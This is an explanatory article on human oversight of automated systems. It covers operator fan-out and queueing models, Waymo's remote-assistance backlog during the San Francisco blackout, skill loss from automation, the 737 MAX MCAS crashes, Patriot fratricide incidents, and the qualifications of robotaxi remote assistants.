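The researchers then ran the whole sequence five times on a small research vessel in a harbour, with a diver's flag as the hazard. A person triggered the alert by hand, the model chose a path, and an operator ashore took over with a joystick and docked the vessel. The sequence worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. Some operators may need less time than that to take over, so the fallback could come too late to cover the gap. In the tests on still images, a faster model took about 7 seconds and made an acceptable choice in 60 percent of scenes. The method also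 assumes that the vessel starts from rest, so it doesn't address what a moving ferry should do while the model is choosing a path.

How immediately the joystick gives the operator control depends on how the software combines the operator's command with the machine's. At first, the software adds the operator's command at half strength to the machine's at full strength, then it gradually shifts all the weight to the operator's. An operator who pushed back exactly as hard as the machine was pushing forward would initially only halve the thrust. At one knot this hardly matters, and the overlap lets the machine resume smoothly if the link drops. On a faster vessel, an operator trying to avoid a swimmer would want the machine's command removed at once.

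Christensen and colleagues used the same five runs to study the interface, asking operators to think aloud and interviewing them afterwards. The operators wanted a permanent, obvious sign of who was in control. They had to keep looking back and forth between the map and the camera view, and asked for the hazard's distance and direction, and the recommended path, to appear on the camera view. They preferred a few words to a paragraph. They also wanted to know when the system had last seen the hazard, because without that they kept searching the water for it themselves.

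## One operator for many machines

The operator who docked the research vessel by joystick looked after only one vessel. A company with a fleet wants each operator to cover many machines, since paying one operator per vehicle saves little over paying a driver. Researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one operator can supervise effectively.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on how much of a person's attention each robot takes up. Let *N* be the neglect time, which is how long the robot works usefully without attention, and *I* the time each interaction takes. The robot then takes up a share *I*/(*N* + *I*) of the operator's attention, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

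FO = (*N* + *I*)/*I* = *N*/*I* + 1

A delivery robot that runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help takes up 4.8 percent of one person's attention, so the fan-out is 21. While that robot runs alone, the operator has time to help 20 others. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the fan-out to 41, so a better display can raise it as much as better autonomy.

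Both times are hard to measure. A neglected robot's performance often declines gradually, so its neglect time depends on how poor a performance the designer will accept. An interaction includes time the operator spends thinking, which an observer can't see. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person actually keeps going, and calculate the interaction time from those. If each robot above stays active for 10.5 minutes per interaction but a person can keep only seven going, each interaction takes 90 seconds, three times as long as the visible help.

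Neglect time also depends on the operator. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) attributes the overestimates of older fan-out models partly to the way they mix robot ability with human behaviour. An operator who doesn't trust the robot may check it every two minutes, even though it could run for ten. If each check takes 30 seconds, the fan-out falls from 21 to 5.

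### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that help arrives the moment a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that machines spend waiting. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because the operator takes time to decide, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help. With a total wait of *W* per interaction, the formula becomes

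FO = *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1

If the operator takes 20 seconds to notice a stopped robot and recall what it was doing, the fan-out in the example drops from 21 to 13. Another 50 seconds of queueing brings it down to 7.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of independent drones, time spent waiting for the operator reduced the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from the operator's loss of situation awareness. The predicted number still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated design that left the operator to manage only the exceptions.

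The correction is rough because a queue delays the machines without adding to the operator's work. Queueing theory accounts for waiting time and the operator's work separately. The table is for the same robot, which works alone for an average of 10 minutes and then needs an average of 30 seconds of help, but here both times vary at random, following exponential distributions.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Robots working alone at any moment |
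|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19 s | 9.2 |
| 16 | 71% | 48 s | 14.2 |
| 21 | 87% | 95 s | 17.4 |
| 30 | 99% | 278 s | 19.8 |

At the theoretical fan-out of 21, a robot waits for help about three times as long as the help takes. Nine more robots increase the number at work by only 2.4, because most of them end up in the queue. A 95-second wait may be harmless on a wide pavement but unacceptable in the middle of a crossing, so even one kind of robot has no single right fleet size.

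### How many machines people have managed

In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer once operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the table above, an operator reaches that point with 16 robots.

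The limit was slightly lower in simulated search and rescue. Huadong Wang, Michael Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people steer 4, 8 or 12 robots through a damaged building while looking for victims through the robots' cameras. Performance improved from 4 robots to 8, then got worse with 12.

Xu and colleagues, who tested drone pilots using a mixed-reality headset, conclude that the pilots could supervise 5 to 10 drones while keeping their situation awareness. Ten seems high, since the pilots' awareness of the drones' state had already dropped sharply at that number. Beyond ten, the pilots tended to stop surveying the fleet and react to problems as they came up. They could do this because a drone with a critical problem could hold its position or fly home while the pilot was steering another.

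People can direct far more machines if they give orders to groups. In US military field trials that Julie Adams and colleagues described in 2023, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles by choosing ready-made tactics, with only short periods of overload. Operators of robotaxis and delivery robots have to respond to requests from each vehicle separately, which that person could not have done for the whole swarm.

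### Delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, announced in December 2026 that one remote operator can oversee more than 20 of its sidewalk robots, up from two or three when the robot service began in February 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, and that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. Lim (2026) gives the same operator ratio in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*.

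If robots need help an eighth as often and each interaction takes as long as before, an operator should be able to cover roughly eight times as many robots, which is about what happened. The company also stopped asking operators to watch every robot continuously and now assigns them a task only when a robot needs help.

These figures come from a company announcement, not a published study. The share of distance is also a poor measure of an operator's workload. At 7,000 autonomous kilometres a month, the other 0.8 percent is about 56 kilometres, but that total doesn't include the time a robot spends standing at a kerb while someone studies its video. The number of interventions per delivery would be more useful, but the company gave only the relative fall, so it could have gone from eight to one or from 0.8 to 0.1. Since the whole fleet has just over 20 robots, the new ratio may only mean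 that one person now covers all of them. It doesn't show what happens when several get stuck at once.

Rojas (2026) retells the announcement in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, under a headline in which remote staff steer the robots through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". Rojas cites Lee's article for the Seoul figures, but that article doesn't support the claim about crosswalks, and it contradicts Rojas's description of someone watching twenty robots at a time.

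### Sharing operators between cars

Waymo's remote agents share one stream of requests, as call centre staff do, and queueing theory predicts that this shortens waits. If ten operators each answer 30-second requests from their own group of cars and are busy 70 percent of the time, a request waits 70 seconds on average. If the same ten people share all the cars, the average wait drops to about 2 seconds, because a request waits only when all ten are busy.

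The drawback of a shared pool is that the operator knows nothing about the car when its request arrives. If learning the situation adds 20 seconds to every request, ten people cannot keep up and the backlog keeps growing. A shared pool therefore depends on requests that an operator can understand from the screen at once.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. By late November it had 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Keeping the same ratio would take about 105 agents on duty.

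Whether that ratio is generous depends on how often the cars request help. Robotaxi firms refuse to publish that figure, so the following request rates are invented. If each of 3,000 cars sends one 30-second request an hour, the requests keep 25 agents busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of agents needed at any moment will usually stay within about 5 of that average, so 40 agents would almost always be enough and 70 would seem excessive.

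Now suppose something makes every car ask five times as often. The cars send 250 requests a minute, which would take 125 agents, and the 70 on duty can answer only 140. The backlog grows by 110 requests a minute. After 20 minutes it reaches 2,200, and a new request waits almost 16 minutes for an answer. Even if the rate then returns to normal at once, the agents need another 24 minutes to catch up. The real backlog would grow more slowly, since a car waiting for an answer sends fewer new requests, but that car may be blocking the road.

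### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

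Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble with them. At about 3 p.m., power cuts at its own facilities led Waymo to start returning cars to their depots. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The cars are designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

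Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as "stoppage events", the commission's term for a car that cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo at first refused to disclose the total, claiming confidentiality. It says the total includes stops for ordinary traffic, and that the car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, which averaged about two per car.

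*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and one bus or tram waited 41 minutes. Waymo's hotline for first responders was a second queue, and it failed at the same time as the first. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

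Most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Refusing new passengers doesn't clear cars that are already stuck, so a company has to suspend service well before its agents fall behind. Koopman, the self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

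According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Those reasons for waiting an hour are understandable, but they also support setting a limit in advance, such as an average wait of two minutes, and no longer taking passengers once the average exceeds it, whatever the power company expects.

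### What the published numbers leave unexplained

Waymo's explanation is probably right, but the figures it has released don't quite account for a backlog. If 7,000 dark signals had each required a 30-second confirmation within a single hour, the requests would have kept 58 agents busy. If Waymo had about 70 agents on duty that evening, as it did two months later, they should have been able to keep up, even with some set aside for other cities.

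Perhaps fewer agents were available, or confirming a dark and crowded intersection took much longer than 30 seconds. Cars may also have sent repeated requests, or requests about other things, such as traffic jams caused by stopped cars.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, suggests that the software for sorting and assigning requests may also have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have. He calls this speculation based on problems he has seen elsewhere in the industry. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, a car may get help from one agent but remain stuck behind a car that is waiting for a different agent.

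Smith also thinks a car is arguably at Level 3 if it waits for advice by pausing in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, because a Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without help.

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. It introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. It can now mark a region as having a power cut. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal. The company has also added an internal alarm for sudden rises in these requests and a system for prioritizing problems.

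Letting cars cross at dark traffic signals without asking an agent is a good fix, provided that they judge the signals well enough alone. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although some of them presumably followed an agent's confirmation. But the fix addresses only one reason many cars might need help at once. An earthquake would bring others, such as blocked roads and police officers directing traffic the wrong way down a street. It might also cut the wireless connection, and then adding agents would not help.

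### Requests that arrive together

A company that staffs for average demand, plus a margin for random variation, assumes that its cars need help independently of one another. This is reasonable when one car meets a double-parked van and another meets a fallen branch. The assumption fails when a single event affects hundreds of cars or when one stopped car blocks the next. It can also fail after a software update that gives every car in the fleet the same fault.

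Much of the research on fan-out, the number of machines one operator can control, assumes that the machines work independently. Cummings and Mitchell simulated independent drones, and Crandall and Cummings (2007), who studied one person controlling several robots, state that they assume the robots perform independent tasks. Their results can help a designer plan staffing for ordinary conditions, but they can't show how many operators are needed when an event such as a blackout affects many machines at once.

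Employing enough people for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and most of them would usually have nothing to do. A company can instead train other staff to step in, reduce the number of cars on the road as the queue grows, or have cars stop waiting and pull over while there is still room. The last two are cheaper and work faster. In San Francisco, if half of the 829 cars had already parked safely by 5 p.m., the agents would have had about half as many to handle.

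Cummings, who has advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman call for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. San Francisco's agencies similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in joint exercises with the city.

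The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the state's new rules, which the department had been drafting since 2024 and which took effect in April 2026. Since July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The department can also order a company to run fewer cars, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

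Companies must now report each "immobilization" too, and say whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Under that definition, Waymo would have had to report only about 60 of its 1,593 stops. The rest would not have counted because the cars eventually drove on by themselves, no matter how long they had waited for an answer. The Assembly's overview mentions no time limit for answering a car's request and no minimum number of agents.

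### Choosing whom to help first

When requests outnumber operators, somebody or something has to decide which machine gets help next. Taking requests in order of arrival is simple but ignores how much harm each delay does. A better rule is to divide the harm per second of waiting by the time the help will take, and help the machine with the highest result first.

Suppose each stopped car causes 1 unit of harm a second. One car has four others stuck behind it and needs 30 seconds of help. Another blocks nobody and needs 10 seconds. Dividing harm per second by seconds of help gives the first a score of 5/30, or about 0.17, and the second 1/10, so the operator should begin with the first. The total harm is then 190 units, compared with 210 in the opposite order. If the software treated each car separately, it would score the first at 1/30 and wrongly put the second ahead of it. The rule requires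 an estimate of how long each answer will take, and it assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, which isn't true of a car that will block an ambulance in two minutes.

Operators may choose poorly when software lets them decide the order of their tasks. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested people who scheduled their own work with several simulated drones. When the software gave explicit recommendations and let them request delays, some became fixated on perfecting the overall schedule, which competed with their other tasks for attention.

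Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2020) tried to automate the choice of which robot to steer while preserving the operator's judgement. Their software modelled a person's priorities from the robots they chose to steer when there were only a few. With a larger fleet, it used the model to pick the robot that the person would probably have chosen if they had looked at them all. In a study with 12 participants, this helped people supervise a simulated navigation task. However, the software can only reproduce priorities that the person showed in the easier conditions, which may not have included problems such as a robot blocking an ambulance.

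In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Ryan Hoque and colleagues extended the problem to several operators. Their method sends people first to robots that have broken a hard constraint and can't continue, and then to those whose software is uncertain or likely to fail. The robots also learn from each intervention, so help given now should reduce later requests. In simulations with 100 robots, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as it did with the alternatives the researchers tested. Each simulated robot worked in its own environment, so none could block another. The researchers also tried the method on four real robot arms with two remote operators.

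## What designs assume about training and expertise

Every estimate of how many machines one operator can cover assumes that the operator gives the right help when a request arrives. To do so, the operator must be able to do the task, know the automation's limits, have practised recently, be fit and available, and have the authority to act. An operator may meet only some of these conditions. The co-pilots of Air France 447 were in their seats and free to act, but they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

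### The practice that automation removes

A designer who distrusts operators automates as much of their work as possible and leaves them the tasks that were too hard to automate. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves operators with the hard tasks and removes the easy ones that used to keep them in practice.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. An experienced operator raising the temperature of a process makes a few well-timed adjustments that move it smoothly to the new level. A beginner adjusts too much and corrects too late, which makes the temperature swing. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so someone who has only watched the automation for a long time may perform like a beginner when they take over. If the temperature then swings, they have to work out whether the cause is a fault in the plant or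 their own last correction.

Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when operators seldom use it. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. Former manual operators were running the automated plants of her day, but later generations would not have their experience.

The machine usually hands over control because something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the largest investment in training. A company that automated to save on skilled staff is unlikely to have budgeted for this training.

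Her first remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impractical, they need a simulator, which must be realistic if they have to react fast. But no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators at one plant switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, which seems to have been their own remedy.

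### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to find out which skills fade fastest, a question Bainbridge's argument does not cover. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

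Their hand-eye skills had held up well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. Yet when they flew this way on arrival at the airport, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 cases and did not make significantly more errors than with the autopilot.

The pilots did much worse when they had to do the missing navigation computer's work in their heads. They lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Fifteen could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment.

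The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. The table gives the number of pilots out of 16.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Left the assigned path or triggered a stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
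| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With the airspeed fault, nearly all the pilots eventually worked out the cause, but usually too late to avoid a stall warning. Half of the pilots triggered at least four warnings, and one triggered 13. Seven pilots had said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures.

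About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their minds drift. That is plausible, but a distractible pilot might also do badly in a difficult simulation without having lost any skill.

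The experiment has two other weaknesses. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. They also told the second pilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions, whereas a normal crew would probably have caught some of the errors.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach without the usual automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and a pilot's control can get noticeably rougher without causing errors that large.

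A newer study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent before it was introduced. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But it suggests that a skill can weaken within months, even in people who do the work constantly, if they have a machine to spot things for them.

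### Practising for failures

One way to reduce complacency is to let trainees see the automation fail. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process using a computer aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked more of the evidence than the others did before accepting the aid's advice, but they still didn't check everything they needed to.

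The failures also have to come as a surprise. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Kent Williams tested airline pilots on emergencies that they regularly practise, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same emergency came unexpectedly. An airline that tests its pilots only on announced emergencies will therefore overestimate how well they would do in flight.

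Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) had two groups of ten pilots practise handling problems in a simulator, one with varied and unpredictable scenarios and the other with a predictable series. The group with unpredictable scenarios did better in a later test with a problem that neither group had practised. The groups were small, but the result fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies.

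Refresher training can slow the loss of an unused skill. In 2014 Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank taught people to run a simulated wastewater plant and gave some of them a refresher before testing them again. The refreshers helped people retain what they had learned. However, the experiment covered weeks, and a real operator may wait years for an emergency.

The 1996 experiment supports the third remedy, regular manual work, because people monitored engines better after ten minutes of doing the task themselves. For pilots, the benefit depends on what they do by hand. Eleven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp but left the flight director on. They then moved the controls themselves while a computer still decided where to steer, so the researchers doubted that this was enough even to maintain the habit of scanning the instruments.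 Similarly, a grid operator who types in settings chosen by software does not practise choosing them.

### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

None of these remedies can prepare pilots for the failure of a system they don't know about. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), the aircraft's pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

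NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what Boeing expected pilots to do if MCAS acted when it should not. MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the control column and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes setting two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

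US certification guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS, so it left out the other alarms that the sensor would cause.

In service, crews faced all of these at once. The false reading made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and made the speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. After the pilots retracted the wing flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine or ten seconds. If they corrected this with the switches on their control wheels, MCAS began pushing the nose down again about five seconds later.

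Three crews met this failure, and each responded differently:

- On the Lion Air jet's flight before its crash, the pilots countered several inputs before the captain cut power to the motor. He restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew worked through three checklists and finished the flight adjusting the stabiliser by hand.
- On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered each push but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
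- On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the pilots discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest that the power was back on. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew seem to have started the right procedure but not finished it. The written warning did not ensure that a crew under this much pressure could complete the procedure.

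The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alarm a failure could set off, and to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpits to show pilots which action to take first.

Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator tests. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond in four seconds. By the time the test pilot responded, the first nose-down push would have been over.

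The four-second assumption affected the aircraft's design as well as the training. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, it helped place the MCAS failure in the "major" category, two steps below "catastrophic". Under US guidance, a major failure was acceptable about once in 100,000 flight hours but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion, and no single fault was allowed to cause a catastrophe. An optimistic estimate of pilot response therefore made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor. Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and the FAA required simulator training.

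### Patriot crews trained in drills

Unlike the Boeing pilots, who did not know about the automation, the crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system knew about theirs and trusted it too much. Patriot needs a person's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. In early April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

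In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces both incidents to decisions made over two decades. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in skies full of aircraft, where it was much easier to misidentify a target. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

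That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through each step. The Army gained great confidence in that mode, then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and cut their training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of such automation and urged caution, but without success.

In 2003 a Patriot system classified a Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the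 system would fire by itself once the launchers were ready. There was no missile, and the interceptor it launched hit an F/A-18.

An Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the board called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Crews qualified by completing procedures correctly. That works for setting up a launcher, where the steps come in a fixed order, but a trainee could pass every separate task and still not understand the air battle.

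Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to practise whole battles under an expert who would immediately explain why a decision was good or bad. They cite estimates that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work. They endorse a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that training include "unbriefed surprises". They warn against simply replaying the 2003 incidents, because the next anomaly may be different.

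*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the Patriot deaths and other military accidents to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software. The two explanations are reasonably compatible. Better training would not have removed the false missile from the screen, and a clearer design would have separated "prepare" from "fire". But a crew that expected software errors would have had a better chance of catching one.

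Hawley had predicted trouble, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution, although the Army's board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training. He is also pessimistic about his own remedy. He writes that the Army later taught crews to question the system's identifications, but did not lengthen training much and still moved people on before they became proficient. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for someone supervising such a fast system.

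An operator who has to ask permission to act needs time for the request as well as for the decision. After the second incident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, began requiring its specific permission for every launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for operators to get permission, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of combat.

### The people who answer a robotaxi's questions

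Remote assistants for driverless vehicles have a more limited job, mostly answering questions. In letters to Senator Markey, Aurora (2026) and six other companies also described these assistants' qualifications, and four of the companies gave working hours.

| Company | Driving licence | Typical shift | Checks on assistants' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | 12 hours, day or night | Recorded sessions, safety analysis after a crash |
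| May Mobility | US | 7 hours 45 minutes | Live observation, simulations of poorly handled cases |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years | 7.5 hours of active work | Weekly audits of selected sessions |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | 9 hours | Sampled cases, monthly coaching, retraining every six months |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold driving licences issued there. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that a licence is the basic proof that someone knows the rules of the road, and that foreign rules will almost certainly differ from US ones. No other company has a comparable policy, although Motional exempts a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a disability.

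Waymo answers that its assistants never drive the cars. It trains its staff in the Philippines in local US road rules, requires good English and checks that their driving licences remain valid. Assistants must pass a test on each type of request before they handle it live. Only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions, the police and other complex events. Waymo also wants centres in several places so that one can take over if another fails. It wants both local and overseas staff so that it can run a growing international service around the clock.

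Certification for specific tasks seems a better guide to an operator's competence than a driving licence. A driving test does not cover judging a flashing light on a small video image, and a licence from one US state does not test the laws of another. The assistant who wrongly cleared a Waymo past a school bus in Austin was working in Michigan. But a local licence reflects experience that a short course may not provide, such as years of stopping for school buses. Waymo measures how often its assistants are correct, and publishing error rates for each type of question and each centre could help show which credential is the better guide.

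In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and, according to Waymo's letter, confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice. An audit of this kind can show that a company trains and tests people as it promises, but not whether the tests are hard enough.

The companies also differ in how they keep assistants fit for work. May Mobility gives them ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked and has a manager assess them before each shift. Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. Its system lets a tired assistant log out at any time and sends the next request to someone else.

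Aurora uses 12-hour shifts. In 2003, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled studies of industrial accidents and estimated that the risk was about a quarter higher over a 12-hour shift than over an eight-hour one. To limit fatigue, Aurora alternates three- and four-day weeks, trains staff about fatigue, gives them time off for it and protects those who report it. These measures help mainly if tired staff recognise that they are tired and say so.

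Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This keeps someone who has misunderstood a rule from repeating the error before they are retrained. It could also discourage assistants from reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. The company needs those reports to fix problems such as a confusing question or a poor camera view.

### What the law requires of the operator

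Most rules on operators specify a qualification, and some also require recent practice. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Operators at existing US nuclear plants must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. They also take regular simulator tests. A pilot can make three landings without ever navigating unaided, so the pilot rule would not have detected the weaknesses that Casner and colleagues found.

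The European Union's AI Act covers more of the five assumptions than most rules do. Developers of high-risk systems, including AI that helps run power grids safely, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", but the Act sets no exam or minimum amount of practice for them. Cars and aircraft remain largely under their own laws. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for uses such as power grids.

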